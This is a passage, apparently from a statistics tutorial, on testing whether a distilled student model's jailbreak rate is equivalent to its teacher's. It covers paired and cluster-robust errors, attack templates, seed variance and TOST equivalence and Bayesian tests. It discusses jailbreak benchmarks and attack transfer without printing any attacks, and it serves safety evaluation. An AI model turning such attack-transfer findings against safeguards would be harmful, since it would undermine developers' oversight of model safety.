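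Those comparisons are between a model and a compressed copy of itself, and a student may disagree with its teacher more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, including unrelated ones, and found a smaller benefit from pairing. As a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so pairing shrinks the error by a factor of about 1.4. The invented example fits this rule, since the paired standard error of 0.63 points falls between the teacher's 0.58 and the student's 0.66.

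Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, but models also seem to overlap in which jailbreak prompts they fail to refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Even when models differed in both pretraining data and pretraining run, their failure rates had a correlation of 0.78 across prompts, after correcting for sampling noise. The overlap might be smaller between models with different safety training.

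A developer can compute the paired error only from prompt-by-prompt labels. For the undamaged Qwen pair of Konig and colleagues, with 4 and 6 jailbreaks in 100 requests, the paired standard error could be anything from 1.4 to 3.2 points, depending on which requests the two models fulfilled. Readers who have only the published rates must fall back on the independent formula, which gives 3.1 points. At least its error is usually on the cautious side, since too large a standard error makes equivalence harder to conclude. (Neither formula works when there are no jailbreaks at all, because both then give a standard error of zero.)

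### Several answers to each prompt

How often random sampling changes the outcome on a prompt depends partly on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

The chance error therefore has two parts. One comes from which prompts the developer happened to draw, and the other from which answers the models happened to give. Sampling K answers per prompt from each model and averaging them reduces only the second part:

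SE = √( (ω² + (σ_T² + σ_S²)/K) / n ).

Here σ_T² and σ_S² are the within-prompt variances of the teacher and the student. A prompt that jailbreaks a model with probability x contributes x(1 − x), which is 0.21 for an attack that works 30% of the time and zero for one that always fails. The term ω² is the variance between prompts in the true gap between the two models (the student's x minus the teacher's), and repeating each prompt more times does not change it.

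Suppose that in the running example 0.024 of the total variance of 0.0399 is within-prompt and the remaining 0.0159 is between prompts.

| Answers per prompt from each model | Standard error with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 points |
| 2 | 0.53 points |
| 5 | 0.45 points |
| 20 | 0.41 points |
| Unlimited | 0.40 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repetitions. The developer can get the correct standard error without estimating the two parts separately, by averaging the K answers to each prompt, subtracting the teacher's average from the student's, and dividing the standard deviation of the 1,000 resulting differences by √1,000.

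Treating five answers to each of 1,000 prompts as 5,000 independent results understates the standard error, giving 0.28 points instead of the true 0.45, and makes the interval far too narrow. With 5,000 different prompts, the standard error would be 0.28 points, so a developer who can write or collect new prompts gains more precision from them than from repeating the same ones.

Miller recommended averaging but had no measurements of how much it would help. Wang later found that in paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the noise from sampling questions, so averaging helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models that each solve about half the problems is around 6 points with the independent formula, 4 points with pairing, and 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging. It is less clear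 whether averaging helps as much with refusals, because most harmful prompts may get a refusal every time, which would leave little within-prompt variance to remove.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the developer wants to study the model at that setting. On a true-or-false test where the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a temperature of 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and the rest into 0. This removes the within-question variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed which kind of noise was larger but left the total about the same.

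Testing at temperature 0 can also understate the safety risk. An attack that works on the student 30% of the time at the normal temperature may be recorded as unsuccessful at temperature 0, even though a user would probably succeed within a few tries.

### Which prompts does the claim cover?

The term ω² belongs in the formula only if the claim extends beyond the prompts in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that Miller's framework does not. Benchmark accuracy is a model's long-run score on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its score on the wider population of similar questions.

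The same distinction applies to jailbreak rates. If the developer wants to compare the models only on these 1,000 prompts, the only chance error comes from sampling the answers. With the variances assumed above, the standard error is 0.49 points for one answer per prompt and 0.22 points for five, and sampling more answers can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. In NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the publication, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

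A claim that a student is as safe as its teacher is nearly always about the wider population of prompts, so the larger standard error is the right one. Even that error is valid only if the tested prompts resemble a random draw from the population, and a developer who assembled them from whatever was available can't be sure that they do.

### Prompts that share a goal or a template

Both formulas also assume that each prompt is drawn independently. Jailbreak benchmarks often violate this assumption because their builders insert each harmful request into several attack templates, which are ready-made texts, such as role-play scenarios, that fit almost any request. For example, the 1,212 human-written jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues took from HarmBench combine 300 requests with 91 templates.

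Suppose the 1,000 prompts of the running example consist of 100 goals, each written in 10 templates. If distillation has weakened the student's refusal to explain identity theft, the student will probably do worse than its teacher on several of the ten identity-theft prompts. The developer learns less from the second and third of these than from a prompt about a new goal.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this redundancy. It is the correlation between the results on two prompts from the same cluster, here the same goal. The total for a cluster of m prompts, each with variance v, has variance

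m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v,

because each of the m prompts is correlated with m − 1 others. Without the correlation the variance would be m·v. The ratio between the two is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten prompts per goal and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 270 independent ones (1,000/3.7). The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, from 0.63 to 1.2 points.

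A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without adjusting for clusters. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the adjusted error was 1.88 times the unadjusted one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, where 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

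Miller's ratios are for one model's score, but the standard error of the difference depends on the correlation in D. If a goal is hard for both teacher and student to refuse, both rates rise and D stays at zero, so pairing can also remove much of the clustering. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates the correlation in D for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, with the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, and reports a median of 0.001.

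Even so, the median design effect was 1.88, because each subject has about 859 questions and a tiny correlation among that many is enough to raise the variance. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair whose gap came mostly from particular subjects. A teacher and student would resemble that pair if the student had lost its resistance to only one kind of attack.

Templates are clusters too. In the running example, each prompt shares its goal with 9 others and its template with 99 others, so the design effect becomes

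1 + 9ρ_goal + 99ρ_template.

If the correlation within a template is only 0.02, the design effect rises from 3.7 to about 5.7, and the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 176 independent prompts. A weak correlation within templates can increase the design effect nearly as much as a strong one within goals because each template has so many prompts.

### Cluster-robust errors and the bootstrap

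In practice the developer doesn't have to guess ρ. A cluster-robust standard error uses the data to measure how far the results within each cluster move together. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula amounts to

SE = √( Σ T_g² ) / n,

where T_g is the sum of D minus its overall average across all the prompts with goal g, and Σ adds up the squares over all goals. If the results within a goal are unrelated, positive and negative terms tend to cancel inside T_g and the formula gives about the same answer as before. If they move together, T_g is large, and squaring makes it larger.

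The running example has 40 discordant prompts. If each belongs to a different goal, the cluster-robust standard error is 0.62 points, almost the same as the simple one. If five goals account for all 25 prompts that jailbreak only the student, and three other goals account for the 15 that jailbreak only the teacher, with five prompts per goal, it is 1.41 points. The rates and their difference are the same in both cases, but the standard error is larger in the second because the discordant prompts come from only eight goals.

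The bootstrap gives a similar answer by simulation. The developer draws 100 goals at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some goals appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn goal is included with all ten of its prompts and both models' labels. The developer computes the difference between the two models' rates, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the standard deviation of these differences as the standard error.

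The bootstrap must resample whole goals, because resampling individual prompts would break up the clusters and repeat the error of the simple formula. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, whether these are repeated answers to one question or questions about a shared passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Prompts that share both goals and templates are arguably a complicated case, and resampling goals alone would not be enough for them.

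*GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for cluster-robust standard errors and warns that the errors come out too small below it. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. One hundred goals meet this minimum, but a developer who wants to generalise to new attacks needs more than ten templates, because adding goals doesn't make up for having too few templates.

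Alternatively, a mixed model estimates the effects of models, clusters and questions together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses one to extend Miller's methods to more than two models, as when a developer compares a teacher with several students. Such a model is easy to misspecify. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions answered by six models, Mandujano Reyes first included a term for each subject but none for each question, and got a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired formula.

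That mixed model, however, uses the same cluster term for every language model, so the term cancels when one language model's score is subtracted from another's. It has no term for a student that does worse than its teacher on some goals but not others, a pattern that increases the standard error of the difference. A developer who uses a mixed model should add such a term or use the cluster-robust formula, which needs no assumption about the pattern.

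### One checkpoint or the whole recipe?

Everything so far concerns one student with a particular set of weights, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to release that student. A claim that a distillation method preserves safety is broader, because repeating the distillation with a new random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples, would produce a different student.

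Let τ be the standard deviation of the true jailbreak rate across such runs. If the developer trains R students and averages their rates, the standard error for the recipe is

SE_recipe = √( SE² + τ²/R ),

where SE is the error from prompts and sampled answers. Suppose τ is 1 point. With a single student, the running example's standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.2 points. Testing that student on 100,000 prompts would only lower it to 1.0, because one seed affects the answers to all the prompts at once. Training five students and testing them on the original 1,000 prompts would bring it below 0.8.

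Estimating τ requires more than one run, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. With five runs, if the rates are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for τ extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models fine-tuned identically except for the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied, in some cases widely when the models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. One run was enough to find the direction of this large effect, but it may not be enough for an equivalence claim, which depends on the size of a small effect.

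Chang and colleagues' 150 models give an idea of where the variation comes from. The researchers pretrained models on each of 25 datasets with three seeds, then gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining seed for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for 19%, with a wide 95% interval of 11% to 37%. This last source of variation is the closest to repeating a distillation from the same starting checkpoint, although these models learned from fixed examples and preferences and had no teacher to match.

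The safety-training seed had more effect on how often a model broke than on which prompts broke it. Two models that shared a pretraining run had a correlation of 0.98 across prompts, compared with 0.81 for models that shared only their data. But the attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs that did not. A developer who looks for the strongest attack on one student and tests later students with only that attack may therefore miss the one that works best on them.

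The choice of judge adds another error that more prompts do not reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language-model judges rate 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Across Messing's safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. When two models are compared, a judge that is equally strict with both adds about the same error to each rate, so most of it cancels in the difference. Disagreements about particular responses cancel only if they affect both models alike, which is less certain when the student words its refusals differently from its teacher.

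## How does the two one-sided tests procedure work?

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic medicine has to show that its product delivers about as much of the drug into the bloodstream as the original. In the usual study, a dozen or more volunteers take both products at different times, and the company compares the drug concentrations in their blood. Each volunteer provides a pair of measurements, just as each prompt does when it is given to both a teacher and its student.

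In the 1980s, many companies still analysed these studies with an ordinary significance test and took a non-significant difference as a sign of equivalence. They added a condition about power to guard against tiny studies. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, called this the power approach and explained why TOST is better in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987).

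### The power approach and its faults

The power approach treats two products as equivalent if the difference between them is not significant at the 5% level and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Hoenig and Heisey later criticised this argument.

In the invented test of 1,000 harmful prompts, the teacher's jailbreak rate was 3.5% and the student's was 4.5%. The student alone fulfilled 25 of the requests, and the teacher alone fulfilled 15, which gave a paired standard error of 0.63 points. McNemar's statistic is (25 − 15)²/(25 + 15) = 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference is not significant. If the developer had declared a margin of 2 points and the true difference were that large, the test would reach significance about 89% of the time. The student would then pass, because the difference is not significant and the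 test had enough power to detect a difference as large as the margin.

Now suppose the developer runs 10,000 prompts and gets the same rates, with 250 and 150 discordant prompts. The standard error falls to 0.20 points, which gives much stronger evidence that the student is only about 1 point worse, well inside the margin. But the student fails because the difference is now highly significant (p < 0.000001). Schuirmann found the same reversal in a drug example with a margin of 20 units. An observed difference of 10 units passed when its standard error was 6 and failed when its standard error was 2.

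The power approach also poorly controls the risk of wrongly concluding equivalence. If the student in the smaller test were really 2 points worse, the significance test would miss the difference 11% of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the two models were equivalent. Many users of the power approach assumed that this error rate was 5% because they ran the significance test at the 5% level. Schuirmann calculated that the rate could reach 6.1% in a study of about 12 volunteers and 11.9% in one of about 100, and that the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

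In very precise studies, the power approach's error rate falls almost to zero, but only because it rarely accepts a product unless the true difference is tiny. For example, with a margin of eight standard errors, it almost never accepts a product whose true difference is 60% of the margin.

### Two null hypotheses and two tests

Let d be the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin. The true difference could be too large in either direction, so TOST has two null hypotheses:

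- The student's true jailbreak rate is at least m points higher than the teacher's.
- The student's true jailbreak rate is at least m points lower than the teacher's.

The test statistics are

z_upper = (m − d)/SE and z_lower = (d + m)/SE.

The statistics z_upper and z_lower measure how many standard errors separate the observed difference from the upper and lower margins. The developer rejects the first null hypothesis if z_upper is above 1.645, and the second if z_lower is. A standard normal variable exceeds this threshold 5% of the time. The developer concludes equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses. The threshold is slightly higher for small studies, such as 1.81 for 12 volunteers, because the standard error is estimated less precisely.

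| Margin | z_lower | z_upper | Larger p-value | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.75 | 1.58 | 0.057 | No |
| 3 points | 6.33 | 3.17 | 0.0008 | Yes |

With a margin of 2 points, the student in the running example narrowly fails. The lower test gives a p-value of about one in a million, so the developer can rule out that the student is 2 points safer than its teacher. But the upper test gives 0.057, so the developer can't quite rule out that it is 2 points less safe. With a margin of 3 points, the student passes easily.

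The developer only needs to report the larger of the two p-values, because if it is below 0.05, the other is too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives an example from psychology. An earlier experiment had found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. In a replication with 184 people, judgements averaged 5.22 in the organic food group and 5.25 in the control group, on a 7-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two p-values were 0.001 and 0.004, so Lakens reported 0.004 and rejected an effect at least that large in either direction.

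TOST also avoids the reversals of the power approach, because for a given observed difference inside the margin, a smaller standard error can't turn a pass into a failure. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates, z_upper for a 2-point margin rises from 1.58 to 5.0, so the student passes. In Schuirmann's drug example, the difference of 10 units fails with a standard error of 6 and passes with a standard error of 2.

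### Why the 90% interval gives the same answer

Passing TOST at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −m and +m. To prove it, multiply both sides of each condition by the standard error and rearrange:

z_upper > 1.645 means m − d > 1.645 · SE, so d + 1.645 · SE < m.

z_lower > 1.645 means d + m > 1.645 · SE, so d − 1.645 · SE > −m.

The 90% interval runs from d − 1.645 · SE to d + 1.645 · SE. The first condition holds exactly when the upper end is below m, and the second holds exactly when the lower end is above −m. Both tests therefore pass exactly when the whole interval lies between −m and m.

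In the running example, the interval runs from −0.04 to 2.04 points, which is just past a margin of 2 and well within a margin of 3. Drug regulators use the same rule. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a generic drug counts as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of its average to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

Researchers used to 95% intervals can use one here, but this amounts to running each test at 2.5% instead of 5%. In the running example, the 95% interval ends at 2.24 points, so the student would need a wider margin to pass.

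The test result is reliable only if the standard error is correct. If the 40 discordant prompts came from eight goals, as in one version of the example, the cluster-robust standard error would be 1.41 points. The 90% interval would run from −1.3 to 3.3 points, so the student would fail even with a margin of 3 points.

### Why two tests at 5% do not give a 10% error rate

Using two tests in TOST does not raise the risk of wrongly concluding equivalence, because both tests must reject to reach that conclusion. False alarms usually add up when researchers run several tests and any one of them can produce an error. If two independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%.

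Suppose the student's true jailbreak rate is exactly 2 points above the teacher's and the margin is 2 points. To wrongly conclude equivalence, the developer must reject the upper null hypothesis, which is true, and this happens 5% of the time. The developer must also reject the lower null hypothesis, and this extra requirement can only make the error rarer. If the true difference is greater than 2 points, the upper test rejects even less often. The same argument applies, with the two tests swapped, to a student that is at least 2 points safer. The true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the two 5% error rates don't add up to 10%.

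Roger Berger and Jason Hsu applied this reasoning to drug trials in 1996 under the name intersection-union test. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast it with the union-intersection method, in which each test needs a level below 5% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. If a developer tests a student on four benchmarks and concludes that it is as safe as its teacher only when it passes all four, each test can stay at the 5% level. The chance of a wrong pass can rise to about 19% with independent benchmarks if the developer instead reports whichever one the student passes.

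Requiring every test to pass makes it harder to reach a true conclusion. A student with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

### Significant or not, equivalent or not

A developer can run a significance test and an equivalence test on the same data. Lakens describes the four possible combinations of results, each of which supports a different conclusion.

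| Difference significant? | Equivalent? | Example | What the developer may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Running example, 3-point margin | "The jailbreak rates are equivalent within 3 points, and we found no clear difference." |
| Yes | Yes | Same rates with 10,000 prompts, 2-point margin | "The student is slightly less safe than the teacher, but by less than 2 points." |
| Yes | No | Gemma student at 51.4%, released teacher at 12.1%, 2-point margin | "The student is less safe than the teacher, and we did not show equivalence." |
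| No | No | Running example, 2-point margin | "The results are inconclusive. We found no clear difference but could not rule out one of 2 points." |

When a difference is statistically significant but within the margin, the developer should report both findings, because some readers may think the margin is too wide.

Failing an equivalence test does not show that the models differ by more than the margin. The running example fails at a margin of 2 points although the estimated difference is only 1 point. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a 2026 reanalysis of experiments on jurors, reports a similar near miss correctly. One of its equivalence tests gave a p-value of 0.051, and the paper calls the result "inconclusive" and "not evidence of equivalence". It adds that the same data would have passed with a margin of 0.25 standard deviations instead of the declared 0.20.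 A developer can likewise mention that the student passes at 3 points, as long as readers know which margin was declared first.

Three-sided testing separates an inconclusive result from a clear failure. *TST Tutorial* describes it as a combination of TOST with tests for a difference larger than the margin. The Gemma student would get the verdict "worse by more than the margin", while the running example with a margin of 2 points would remain undecided. The extra tests do not reduce the chance of showing equivalence. The true difference can lie in only one of three regions (below, between or above the margins), so the error rates again do not accumulate.

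### When only one direction matters

A student that is much safer than its teacher fails standard TOST. Suppose that on 1,000 harmful prompts, the student fulfils 5 requests that the teacher doesn't, and the teacher fulfils 35 that the student doesn't. The student's jailbreak rate is 3.0 points lower, with a 90% interval for the difference from −4.0 to −2.0 points. With a margin of 2 points, the student fails the test because the interval extends below −2, even though the difference is an improvement.

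A non-inferiority test uses only the upper half of TOST. Its null hypothesis is that the student's jailbreak rate is at least m points higher than the teacher's, and the developer rejects it if z_upper exceeds 1.645. This is equivalent to checking that the upper end of the 90% interval is below m. The safer student passes by a wide margin. The student in the running example still fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with a margin of 3, because the upper test determined both of those results in TOST.

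For most safety claims, this one-sided test is the better choice. But a student that refuses everything would pass it, so the developer also needs a non-inferiority test on the over-refusal rate. Its null hypothesis is that the student's rate exceeds the teacher's by at least some margin. The developer claims that the student is no less safe and no more prone to over-refusal, within the stated margins, only if it passes both tests. Because it must pass both, each test can use the 5% level.

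Suppose the developer in the running example also gives both models 1,000 harmless prompts. The student refuses 18 that the teacher answers, and the teacher refuses 12 that the student answers. The student's over-refusal rate is therefore 0.6 points higher, with a standard error of 0.55 points, so the upper end of the 90% interval is 1.5 points. If the margin for over-refusal is 2 points, the student passes this test. But if the margin for jailbreaks is also 2 points, the student fails that test, and the combined claim fails because it requires passing both.

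The *SafeSteer* students refuse far fewer harmless prompts than their teachers, so they would also pass the one-sided test of over-refusal, although they would fail a two-sided test.

The two-sided test is appropriate when the claim is that the models behave alike. For example, a developer might test attacks on a cheap student and apply the results to an expensive teacher. If the student were much safer than the teacher, the results would be misleading, because attacks that fail on the student might work on the teacher.

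A developer who planned both tests can still report non-inferiority if only the lower test fails. The upper test alone has an error rate of at most 5%, so dropping the lower test from the claim does not increase the chance of wrongly declaring a less safe student non-inferior.

### Objections to a pass-or-fail verdict

The running example fails the test with a 2-point margin because its interval ends at 2.04. One fewer jailbreak could have let it pass, even though the developer would know almost the same about the student. Tomek and colleagues recommend always reporting the size of the difference, ideally with its uncertainty. They consider strict pass-or-fail rules useful where researchers need formal control of errors, as in clinical trials and regulation, but possibly unnecessary in exploratory work. In exploratory work, a reader can treat the TOST p-value as a graded measure, with smaller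 values giving stronger support for equivalence.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue for reporting the smallest margin at which the data would pass, rather than fixing a margin at all. For TOST this is |d| + 1.645 · SE, or 2.04 points in the running example. The developer would write that the student's jailbreak rate is less than 2.04 points above the teacher's, with 95% confidence, and readers could decide whether that is good enough.

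This is at least as informative as a verdict, since anyone with a margin in mind can check whether it is above 2.04. Koobs and Koning argue that a verdict at a single margin is enough for a decision-maker only if all that matters is which side of that margin the true difference is on. A company deciding whether to release a student would probably care whether the difference might be 2.1 points or 10.

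Critics object that the data always pass at the reported margin, because they determine it. Koobs and Koning cite a calculation that data from a repeat of the same experiment would pass at the old margin only half the time. They reply that this doesn't matter, because the reported margin is a bound on the true difference and should be judged as one. That seems right when the aim is to inform readers, but a developer who has promised not to release a student that fails still needs to declare a margin in advance. Otherwise, the developer could look at the bound first and then decide it is acceptable.

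The significance level must also stay fixed. In the running example, the smallest passing margin is 2.47 points at the 1% level, 2.04 at 5% and 1.81 at 10%. If a developer looks at all three and picks the 10% level to get below 2 points, the test no longer has the stated error rate. Koobs and Koning offer a method that lets developers choose the level afterwards. It uses e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The method controls the average ratio of the actual error rate to the chosen level, instead of the usual error rate.

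### Low power in small samples

TOST can be very hard to pass with little data. Schuirmann calculated that when the margin is twice the standard error, two identical products have less than a 25% chance of passing in a study with 40 degrees of freedom (roughly 40 volunteers). If the standard error is larger than the margin divided by 1.645, passing is impossible because the 90% interval is wider than the space between the margins.

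Konig and colleagues tested a Qwen teacher and student on 100 prompts. By the independent formula, the standard error of the difference in jailbreak rates is about 3.1 points. With a margin of 5 points, the pair could not have passed the equivalence test even if their jailbreak counts had been equal. A sample of 100 prompts contains too little information for a verdict, so this is not a flaw in the procedure.

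Statisticians have proposed equivalence tests that are easier to pass. One, by Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson, uses the difference between the two one-sided p-values as its p-value. Schuirmann gives an example in which the one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40. Neither one-sided test comes close to ruling out a large difference, but the Hauck and Anderson p-value is 0.04, so the products count as equivalent. Schuirmann rejected the method in that form and remarked that a study can be inadequate.

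Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, describe a better-founded alternative, which statisticians call the optimal test. The developer concludes that the student and teacher are equivalent if the absolute observed difference is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that a student whose true difference equals the margin falls below it only 5% of the time. In the running example, where the margin is 2 points, the thresholds for this test and TOST are both 0.96 points to two decimal places, so the observed difference of 1.0 points fails both tests.

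The two tests can give different results when data are scarce. With a standard error of 3.1 points and a margin of 5, an observed difference below about 0.7 points passes the optimal test, while nothing passes TOST. But a tie would pass the optimal test even with a margin of 0.1 points, and 100 prompts are too few to establish that two jailbreak rates are that close. TOST cannot show equivalence with so little data, which is arguably an advantage for a safety claim.

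### Bayesian alternatives

To calculate the probability that the student is nearly as safe as its teacher, a developer needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible difference between the two models was before the test. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data into a posterior distribution, and calculate from it the probability that the true difference lies inside the margins.

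With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, the posterior in the running example is approximately normal, with a mean of 1.0 points and a standard deviation of 0.63. The probability that the true difference is within 2 points is 94.3%, and within 3 points it is 99.9%. The probability that the student is less safe than its teacher is also 94.3%, because the mean is midway between 0 and 2. This result is easier to explain than a narrowly failed test, because we can say that the student is probably a little less safe than its teacher, but probably by less than 2 points.

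The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a decision rule based on the posterior. The researcher compares the 95% highest density interval, the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability, with a region of practical equivalence (ROPE). *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that this region is the same as the range between two equivalence margins. The researcher accepts equivalence if the interval lies inside the region, rejects it if the interval lies outside, and stays undecided if the interval overlaps an edge. In the running example, the interval is −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the researcher stays undecided with a margin of 2 and accepts equivalence with a margin of 3.

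Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, prefer to report the posterior probability inside the region directly and accept equivalence when it exceeds 95%. They point out that "undecided" could describe a posterior almost entirely inside the region or one half outside it.

A Bayes factor measures how much the data should change one's mind. It compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, here that the true difference is inside the margins and that it is outside them. Liao and colleagues show that it can be calculated from two probabilities. Let P₀ be the prior probability that the difference is inside the margins and P the posterior probability. The Bayes factor in favour of equivalence is then

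BF = [P/(1 − P)] / [P₀/(1 − P₀)].

The table applies this to the running example with a margin of 2 points and three normal priors centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior probability inside | Posterior probability inside | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 68% | 96.5% | 13 |
| 5 points | 31% | 94.7% | 40 |
| 20 points | 8% | 94.4% | 193 |

The posterior probability hardly depends on the prior, but the Bayes factor changes by a factor of 15. A wide prior gives a lot of weight to differences of 20 or 30 points, which fit the data very poorly, so the hypothesis of a large difference predicts the data badly. Liao and colleagues explain that the posterior probability is steadier because a wide prior also starts with less probability inside the margins, which largely cancels this effect.

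Small changes in the posterior probability can decide a close case. The student passes the 95% rule with the narrowest prior but fails it with the other two. The narrowest prior assumes that distillation rarely changes the jailbreak rate by more than about 4 points, which is optimistic given the much larger changes in some published studies. A developer should therefore declare the prior in advance, like the margin, and report results for more than one prior.

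Campbell and Gustafson describe a simulation study by Linde and colleagues, who recommended Bayes factors over TOST and the ROPE rule because those two were poor at detecting equivalence in small samples. But the study used each method's conventional thresholds, such as a Bayes factor of 3 or 10, and these allow different rates of wrong passes, so it doesn't establish that Bayes factors have more power than TOST when those rates are equal.

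Campbell and Gustafson repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets in each of 1,836 scenarios, after adjusting the thresholds so that each method would falsely indicate equivalence at most 5% of the time. The Bayes factor, the ROPE rule and the optimal test then performed almost identically. TOST did worse in small samples with narrow margins. Keeping the Bayes factor within the 5% limit required thresholds between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the prior, the margin and the sample size.

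In the running example, the Bayes factor with the 5-point prior is 40, so a developer using a threshold of 10 would conclude equivalence within 2 points. But at that threshold, a student that was really 2 points worse would also pass about 19% of the time. Keeping this error rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 46, and the student narrowly fails, as it does under TOST. The threshold of 10 appeared to give more power than TOST because it allowed more wrong passes.

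Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers should choose between the methods on principle rather than performance. A regulator who wants to limit how often unsafe students pass has a good reason to use TOST. A developer with relevant earlier evidence, such as results from students trained the same way, can include it in a prior, which TOST does not allow.

Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that neither a test nor a probability is enough, because declaring two products equivalent is a decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong. If every additional jailbreak does the same amount of harm and the prior is flat, the expected harm from replacing the teacher in the running example equals that of 10 additional jailbreaks per 1,000 harmful requests. The developer should replace the teacher if the savings outweigh that harm, whether the 90%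 interval ends at 1.96 or 2.04 points. This requires putting a monetary value on the harm from a jailbreak, which many developers would find harder than choosing a margin.

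## How large a difference can be called negligible?

The student in the running example fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with a margin of 3, so the verdict depends on the margin someone chose. The 1,000 prompts show roughly how far apart the two jailbreak rates are, but statistics can't determine how much additional harm is too little to matter. Someone has to judge that before seeing the results.

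Developers may not be the right people to choose the margin. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, argue that researchers should leave this choice to an independent party because researchers have an incentive to publish. A developer who will save money by releasing the student model has at least as strong an incentive to choose a wide margin.

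### Counting the extra harmful answers

One way to justify a margin is to convert it into harmful answers. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a day, a student that is 3 points worse than its teacher will give 300 more harmful answers a day, or about 110,000 a year. The calculation also works backwards:

margin = tolerable extra harmful answers per day / harmful requests per day.

A company that would tolerate 20 more harmful answers a day needs a margin of 0.2 points. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) similarly recommends that drug companies base their margins for safety comparisons on an acceptable increase in risk.

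The least certain step in this estimate is going from the benchmark to real use. Suppose only a tenth of the harmful requests use attacks like those in the benchmark, and both models handle the rest equally well. Then a 3-point difference on the benchmark means 30 extra harmful answers a day instead of 300. The number could also rise above 300 if people learn which attacks work on the student and start using them.

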